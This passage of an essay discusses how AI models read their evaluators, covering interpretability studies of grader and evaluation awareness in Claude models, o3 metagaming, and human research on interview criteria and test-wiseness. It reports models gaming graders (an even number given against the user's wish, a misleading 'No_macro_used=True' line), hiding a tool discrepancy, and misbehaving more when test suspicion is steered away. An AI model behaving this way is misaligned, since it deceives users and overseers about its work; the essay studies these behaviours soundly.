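Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested Opus 4.6 on a version of the task in which o3 had given an even number instead of the odd one the user wanted. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number too, and never mentioned the reward for even numbers. To steer the model, the researchers edited the NLA's descriptions so that even numbers were penalised, used the reconstructor to turn the original and edited descriptions into activations, and added the difference at a single token. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and adding a random direction had less effect. So the state the NLA described influenced the choice, although Šekrst and Geld point out that it could be a representation of the instructions and not a belief about a grader.

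The comparison with blinders fails in several ways. Pfungst could see that the blinders blocked the horse's view, but a researcher has to infer what a direction represents. Anthropic built one direction by contrasting prompts about testing with prompts about conversation, and later found that it could also make the model friendlier. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* took four steering methods from Anthropic's reports and tried them on another model, Kimi K2.5. Only one worked, and it changed how harmfully the model behaved as well as its awareness of being tested.

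Steering also differs from the horse's blinders in that it interferes with the model's internal computation. A steered model might do worse just because steering disrupted it, so researchers also steer with unrelated directions and compare the results.

Steering usually weakens a concept without removing it, and the cue is still in the prompt, so if the model's behavior doesn't change, the concept may not matter or the steering may have been too weak. Even successful steering doesn't prove that a direction is a good detector. In the experiment with the § symbol, adding one direction raised the symbol's rate on harmful requests from 5% to 41%, but the same direction was no better than guessing at predicting where the symbol would appear without steering.

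### Grader awareness in Claude Mythos 5

The most detailed attempt to trace evaluator-reading inside a leading model is in Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's researchers studied the coding tasks used to train the model, which they divided into sets with a higher and a lower risk of "grader hacking", or exploiting an LLM judge to get more reward.

Researchers took 50 random tokens from the text the model had written in each transcript, ran an NLA on them and checked the resulting descriptions for references to a grader. Another Claude model then read the descriptions that contained such references in context, decided whether the transcript showed grader awareness that the model had not voiced, and classified each case as *nominal* or *exploitative*. In nominal awareness, the model's internal state registers that a grader exists. In exploitative awareness, that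 state also involves how the grader will interpret the model's actions.

An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, provides a clear example of the exploitative kind. It was told to do a task without macros (small reusable pieces of code), but it used one and added a line that read "No_macro_used=True". The NLA's descriptions presented the line as a way to mislead a grader, though the model's written output never mentioned a grader.

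Sampling 50 tokens can produce both false positives and misses. If the NLA wrongly mentions a grader for one token in 1,000, then 1 − 0.999^50, or about 5%, of transcripts will contain at least one false mention. At one token in 100, the share rises to 39%. This is presumably why Anthropic added the second check. If only 10 tokens in a reply of 5,000 carry a sign of the grader, a sample of 50 will miss all of them about 90% of the time. Something like this happened in a test of whether Opus 4.6 would resort to blackmail, where the NLA flagged fewer transcripts than the model's own written remarks did.

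In Mythos 5's training, most grader awareness was nominal rather than exploitative, and the model's text almost never revealed either kind. Both kinds of awareness were much more common in the high-risk tasks, and the exploitative kind hardly occurred anywhere else.

Because NLAs can produce made-up claims, the researchers cross-checked these results with probes. They built the probes by contrasting the prompt "The Assistant is writing code:" with versions that added a training episode, a grade for correctness or style, or an LLM judge. On the same 50 tokens, the probes gave higher scores in the high-risk tasks than in the low-risk ones. This is weak evidence on its own because the two sets of tasks differ in other ways. Within the high-risk tasks, the probes also gave higher scores to transcripts that the NLA had flagged, which is stronger evidence. But both methods use the same activations,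 so they could still be wrong in the same way.

Grader awareness rose during training in the high-risk tasks, with a larger increase in the nominal kind. The researchers also used a monitor that searched the written reasoning for references to nonexistent guidelines or instructions. It flagged a growing share of transcripts, but far fewer than the NLA did. This fits the rise in metagaming in o3 and suggests that o3's written reasoning also showed only part of it.

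### What happened when Anthropic weakened it

The researchers then steered the model away from grader awareness on some of the high-risk tasks. The three habits they measured in the model all became less common: flagging minor decisions as judgement calls, drawing attention to its own good conduct, and announcing that it had followed the user's instructions. The model also earned less of the reward these tasks give for behaviour, and the most specifically targeted steering direction reduced this reward the most.

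Some of that reward therefore seems to have depended on the model's representation of a grader. Anthropic adds that steering mostly did not change the content of the solutions or the approach to the problem. If so, the model was reading the evaluator to decide how to present its work, and doing the programming separately. But the researchers only observed this and did not report how often the code worked with and without steering, the figures we would most need to separate the two skills.

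They used a different version of Mythos 5 from the one Anthropic released, and they warn that the differences could significantly change the results. They also used only one unrelated direction as a control, built from sentences about a train arriving at and leaving a station. Arbitrary directions can affect a model's behaviour more than we might expect, so one control is not much.

Grader awareness is only one cause of these habits. When the researchers edited training prompts to look more like ordinary use, the habits became less common and the reward fell, but grader awareness fell only modestly, so something else in the prompts must have encouraged the same style. Grader awareness was low in transcripts of real use inside Anthropic, so users may see less of this style than the training transcripts suggest. That may not be a problem, since some of the habits are not obviously desirable.

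### Weakening the suspicion of a test

Anthropic also used this method to test whether reducing evaluation awareness would make Mythos 5 behave worse. It chose 200 audit scenarios in which the model was especially likely to mention being tested, and steered against three directions. One came from prompts about an agent that behaves differently when watched. Steering against it made the model mention tests less and misbehave more, for example by accepting claims of authorisation it could not verify. The other two had smaller and less consistent effects.

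It is hard to say how much of this came from evaluation awareness. Anthropic also steered with five unrelated directions, and says that their effects on misbehaviour were "comparable or smaller". The best reason to think that the watched-agent direction did more than disrupt the model is that only this direction also clearly reduced remarks about tests.

In transcripts of the cases that changed most, the steered model often still noticed a problem while reasoning, but then went ahead or left the problem out of its answer. Anthropic suggests that when a model suspects a test, the suspicion may contribute more to its acting on a concern than to its noticing one. Such a model would pass a test of whether it could recognise a risky request, but might still approve the request in ordinary use.

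Anthropic also saw modest increases in misbehaviour when it steered earlier models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5. The increases are hard to compare across models because Anthropic varied the steering strength, using up to 0.1 on its scale for Opus 4.6 but only 0.01 for Mythos 5.

The later card for Mythos 5.1 doesn't add much. It again reports unspoken evaluation awareness. In one case, the model's internal state indicated that it suspected a test of whether it would take an unauthorised action, and it took the action anyway. So correctly suspecting a test doesn't reliably make a model behave well.

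Anthropic's measures of awareness also gave inconsistent results. For Mythos 5, it compared probes, NLA descriptions and the model's own rating, given afterwards, of how likely the conversation was to be a test. All three distinguished tests from real use and gave higher readings in more suspicious scenarios, but they correlated only weakly with one another. In audits based on real coding sessions, the probes gave scores similar to those for actual use, while the NLA and the model's ratings were markedly higher. A tester who used only the probes would have concluded that those audits seemed as real to the model as actual use. Evaluation awareness may have several parts, or some of the instruments may be poor.

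### Tracing a score to its source

To find out how much of a coding score comes from reading the grader, researchers could combine steering with an independent measure of success. They would run the same tasks without steering, with several unrelated directions and with steering against grader awareness, then have an LLM judge mark the work and hidden tests check the code. Suppose the results were these:

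| | Judge's mark | Code that passes hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 80 | 75% |
| Unrelated directions | 79 | 74% |
| Against grader awareness | 70 | 74% |

About nine of the judge's 80 points would depend on the grader direction, but the ability to write working code would not. The nine points would be an estimate, because the steering might leave some grader awareness in place or weaken something else as well. A fall in the last column would be harder to interpret, because a model that thinks less about hidden tests may also write its code less carefully.

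Researchers can sometimes trace where a single answer came from. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator tool they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool. A separate method, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output, showed that the model had drawn on both numbers but more strongly on its own.

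In that case, the answer alone showed which number the model had used. The same kind of tracing would be more useful when a user's hint is correct, because a model that solves the problem and one that copies the hint then give the same answer. But tracing takes a lot of work for each prompt, so it would suit a few important answers better than a benchmark of thousands.

Even if researchers find no sign that a model is aware of a grader, the model may not have earned its score through skill at the task. It could have memorised the answers or taken them from hints in the prompt, neither of which requires representing a grader. Outsiders can't run these checks on closed models unless the developer gives them access to the activations, so for most of the strongest models they have to rely on the developer's account or on behavioural tests.

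## When is reading the evaluator part of the task?

Blind tests and conflict trials treat evaluator-reading as contamination. But it is also a skill, and nobody can do some tasks well without it.

Clever Hans could not do arithmetic, but he noticed movements so small that his questioners didn't know they were making them. He would have scored well on a test of sensitivity to human movement. Psychologists test a related skill in dogs by hiding food under one of two cups, pointing to it and recording which cup the dog chooses. They also run trials without pointing to check that the dog isn't just smelling the food. A dog passes this test by following the pointing hand. A police dog that goes wherever its handler is looking may be using much the same skill, but it spoils a drug search.

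AI assistants need to read their evaluators in a similar way. Someone who asks a model to improve an email to their landlord may not say whether it should sound firm or friendly, so the model has to work that out from the draft and whatever else the person has written. That person will also judge the result, and a model that didn't consider the tone they wanted would be a worse assistant.

### What job interviews reward

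Research on hiring has measured this skill directly. Interviewers often don't tell candidates which qualities they are rating, and neither do observers at an *assessment centre*, where candidates do simulated work. *A Different Look at Why Selection Procedures Work* (Kleinmann, Ingold and colleagues, 2011) reviews studies of candidates' "ability to identify criteria", meaning how accurately they work out what the assessors are looking for.

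To measure skill at reading evaluators, researchers ask candidates after each exercise or question to write down what they think it was assessing, with examples of relevant behaviour. Trained raters score each guess from 0 (no match with the intended quality) to 3 (a complete match). Candidates therefore can't score well just by believing they are perceptive.

In the studies reviewed, the ability to work out what assessors wanted correlated with scores in interviews, assessment centres and personality questionnaires, at 0.23 to 0.49 (0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). That is to be expected, but the ability also seems to predict how well people do their jobs.

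In *Why do Situational Interviews Predict Job Performance?*, Ingold, Kleinmann and colleagues (2014) gave 97 people a practice interview for a management trainee post. Six questions described situations at work and asked what the candidate would do. In one, a colleague questions the candidate's project during the candidate's presentation and starts private conversations. The best answer was to ask the colleague firmly to stop, respond to the objections and carry on. Nobody told the candidates that this question measured assertiveness. The candidates' supervisors at their actual jobs rated their performance without knowing how they had done in the interview.

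Oostrom, Melchers and colleagues (2015), in *Why Do Situational Interviews Predict Performance?*, tested the rival explanation that interviews work because people later do what they said they would. They interviewed 101 students for a sales manager's job, then showed them video clips in which an actor played, for example, an employee who had been shirking. The students replied to a webcam as if the situation were real. Half the clips matched situations from the interview and half were new.

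| Study and later performance | Correlation with ability to identify criteria | Correlation with interview score | Interview correlation after controlling for the ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingold and colleagues: supervisors' ratings | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Oostrom and colleagues: situations from the interview | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Oostrom and colleagues: new situations | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.58 |

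The students mostly behaved as they had said they would, but this doesn't seem to be why the interview worked. If it were, the interview should have predicted behaviour better in the situations it covered than in those it didn't. It predicted behaviour about equally well in both.

The last column shows that the ability to identify criteria explains only part of the interview's success. Ingold and colleagues emphasise that the interview was no longer a significant predictor after they controlled for this ability. That means little by itself, because with 97 people any correlation below about 0.20 misses the usual threshold for significance. A separate test found that the fall from 0.24 to 0.19 was significant, but small.

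*Situation assessment as an ignored factor in the behavioral consistency paradigm* (2013), an assessment-centre study, found a similar result with 124 people in a simulated selection process. Kleinmann and colleagues report that the ability to identify criteria correlated 0.27 with supervisors' ratings of job performance, compared with 0.21 for the assessment centre's score.

It is less clear how these correlations relate to the quality of anyone's work. Like the interview, Oostrom's simulation had undisclosed criteria, and it measured the same six qualities. A student who was good at guessing the criteria in one would presumably be good at it in the other. Supervisors' ratings are better evidence, but supervisors are graders too. An employee who works out what the boss values may do more useful work, or may only look better to the boss. Counting sales or errors could help distinguish these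 two possibilities.

### Is it just intelligence or charm?

The ability to identify assessors' criteria overlaps only slightly with intelligence and social skill, so those traits may not fully explain why people who have this ability also do well in interviews and at work. Kleinmann and colleagues report correlations of 0.20 to 0.30 with intelligence and about 0.20 with a video test of social perceptiveness. In the assessment-centre study, the ability to identify criteria explained an extra 5% of the variation in job performance after the researchers had accounted for intelligence.

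Intelligence may help candidates partly because it helps them guess the criteria. When Kleinmann and colleagues accounted for the ability to identify criteria in data from one earlier study, intelligence no longer significantly predicted interview or assessment-centre scores. This fits their explanation, but a correlational study can't establish causation.

Comparisons within the same person are more convincing. In a 1993 study, candidates got higher ratings on the qualities they had identified than on those they had missed. Someone's general intelligence can't explain why they did better on one quality than another. However, candidates wrote their guesses after the exercise, so some may have named assertiveness because they remembered being assertive. Some qualities may also be easier to spot and to show.

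Employers could remove the guesswork by telling everyone the criteria. In some studies, this measured each quality more accurately but made the scores worse at predicting later performance, a trade-off The Psychologist also describes. Scores in one assessment centre correlated 0.62 with scores in a second when candidates had to guess the criteria in the first, but 0.34 when they knew them. In a flight simulation study, ratings of people's directiveness correlated 0.43 with how directive they said they were in the cockpit a year later if they didn't know what the simulation was rating, and −0.02 if they did.

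Kleinmann and colleagues take this as evidence that guessing the criteria is a useful skill at work. But people who know that someone is rating their directiveness can also act more directive than usual for an hour, so the rating shows what they can do rather than what they normally do. That seems to explain the flight results better, since skill at guessing criteria has no obvious connection with being directive a year later.

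### When exam skill adds marks but no knowledge

Researchers who study school exams have viewed a similar skill less favourably. In 1965, the educational researcher Jason Millman and two colleagues analysed *test-wiseness*, the ability to use features of a test or its setting to get a high score. They treated it as logically independent of knowing the subject. For instance, a student who notices that a history teacher always makes the correct option the longest can gain marks without knowing any history.

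But their list of test-wise strategies also included answering a question as its author intended. A student who realises that a one-mark question about the causes of a war needs only a phrase is also reading the examiner, but still has to know a cause to answer it.

A history exam is supposed to measure historical knowledge, and noticing that the correct option is often the longest doesn't help anyone answer historical questions outside the exam. An interviewer's unstated wish for assertiveness may well resemble a future boss's, so detecting it can be useful on the job too. It's therefore consistent to welcome skill at reading evaluators in interviews and try to keep it out of exams.

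### Is thinking about graders only common sense?

Schoen and Nitishinskaya's study of metagaming prompted a similar disagreement. In 2026, a critic argued online that their distinction between what is inside and outside a scenario makes ordinary interpretation look suspicious.

The argument starts from the fact that a model sees only the text of its prompt. Suppose two people send it the same programming task. One thinks the model shouldn't consider how its work will be checked, while the other assumes it will, as any sensible programmer would. Thinking about the check is then metagaming in the first case and part of the job in the second. To tell which case it is in, the model has to think about why the person wrote the prompt, which also means thinking about something outside the scenario.

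In the critic's main example, which came from the study itself, a version of o3 received a benchmark question inside another question, which asked whether the text was "part of a process by which developers oversee your behavior". The model speculated about who had written this and tried to remember the dataset. The critic found the wording so unclear that they looked up the intended answer in the original paper. A question about a text's purpose seems hard to answer without thinking about its author.

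The critic also complains more broadly that researchers blame models for failing to do things nobody had clearly asked for. In one example from 2016, an AI system playing a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. Its designers had rewarded it for the game's score, and the game doesn't give points for progress around the course. On the critic's view, the designers made the mistake. That seems fair for a simple game-playing program, which couldn't have inferred what they meant, but it is less persuasive for a language model, which can often infer what a person meant and may do something else anyway.

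One of the study's authors replied that the critic had treated its most confusing example as typical. The study included that example to show how hard a model's reasoning can be to classify. The author agreed that the write-up should have explained this and that the concept needs a better definition, but also noted that the study itself had called metagaming "convergently useful reasoning".

The study also contains clearer cases. In one, the prompt told the model not to use code for a calculation, which left little doubt about what the person wanted. The model considered secretly using code to get a more accurate answer. It decided not to, but it should worry us that it complied because someone might catch it.

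The critic is right that the boundary of a "scenario" often depends on what its author intended. OpenAI's published definition partly deals with this by excluding cases where the prompt itself gives all the available information about grading and oversight. People who want the model to think about grading can therefore say so, but most won't think to. When they don't, counting references to graders will mix sensible interpretation with something more troubling. It is more useful to ask what the model would do if it believed that nobody would check. The critic doesn't deny that this can matter, and accepts that models adapt to what they believe graders want.

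### Whose wishes define success?

These cases suggest that reading the evaluator counts as competence when the work is for that person and their wishes define success, but not when success is independent of the evaluator.

We can imagine that the evaluator wanted something different and ask whether the right result would change. The right email to a landlord would change if the sender wanted to sound friendly instead of firm, but the right sum would stay the same even if an arithmetic examiner hoped for a different answer. It also matters whose wishes we change. When o3 gave an even number because the grader rewarded one, its score improved, but the answer was wrong because the user it was working for had asked for an odd number.

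A mathematical proof is the easiest case, because its validity doesn't depend on who reads it. A model that learns which gaps its marker tends to miss has not become better at proving things. But a proof also has to be understandable, and it takes skill to judge how many steps to spell out for first-year students or for specialists. A single mark for "quality" would mix validity with clarity, so it would be better to have a program check the logic and ask the intended readers about the explanation.

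Taken literally, the criterion is too narrow, because it would exclude one of a tutor's most important skills, reading the student. Good tutors watch for hesitation and work out what a student has misunderstood. But the student's wishes don't define success, since a student may want to stop early or hear that a wrong answer is right.

We can fix this by adding that reading a person also counts as part of the task when facts about that person are part of the problem. For a tutor, these facts include what the student misunderstands, but they include which kinds of explanation earn a good rating only if those explanations also help the student learn.

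Reading the evaluator is part of some code review judgments but not others. If a change to a shared program accidentally deletes users' files, a model reviewing it should report the fault whatever the programmer hopes to hear. But the project's maintainers can decide how to name things and how much complexity to accept, so the reviewer should learn their preferences. They also decide what the program is for, so their wishes can settle whether some behaviour is a bug. A reviewer who ignores a fault because the programmer wants quick approval is following the programmer's wishes instead of the maintainers'.

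Reading the audience is most of the skill in writing a persuasive essay. A resident who wants the town council to keep a bus route should find out whether the councillors care more about cost or about elderly passengers. The councillors' beliefs are part of the task, even though the essay is for the resident. If a teacher marks the essay, knowing that the teacher likes long quotations is not part of that task, because it may do nothing to persuade the council.

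The answer is less clear if the teacher marks the essay by imagining how the council would react. The writer then has to satisfy the teacher's idea of the council, which may be partly right. Training with a reward model that predicts users' ratings raises the same problem. A model that learns to score well with it learns something about what users want and something about the reward model's mistakes. Testers can't tell from the score how much of each it has learned, so they would have to go back to the users.

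A medical answer can involve both kinds of question. Whether a mole is cancerous doesn't depend on what the patient hopes. But if two treatments work about equally well and have different side effects, the better choice depends partly on which side effects the patient would rather live with, and a model that ignored that preference would give worse advice. A model that softened the diagnosis because the patient sounded frightened would be misusing its ability to read people, although the same ability could help it explain the diagnosis kindly. The criterion doesn't settle what to do if a patient would rather not know. That depends on how we weigh the patient's right to decide against the harm that not knowing might do.

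Job interviews are a similar mixed case. An employer's wishes partly define good work, and candidates who can infer them may need less supervision. But whether a pilot's landing is safe doesn't depend on the airline's approval. A candidate's ability to guess what the interviewer wants is therefore better evidence about some parts of a job than about others.

The criterion is least helpful when a person's own wishes conflict. Suppose a writer asks a model for its opinion of her novel. She plainly hopes for praise, but she also wants a publisher to accept the book. The work is for her and she defines success, so the model should read her wishes, but the criterion doesn't tell it which wish to serve. Praise may please her now but leave her with a weaker book, and blunt criticism may make her give up. The model can ask what kind of feedback she wants, but people who want praise don't always say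 so.
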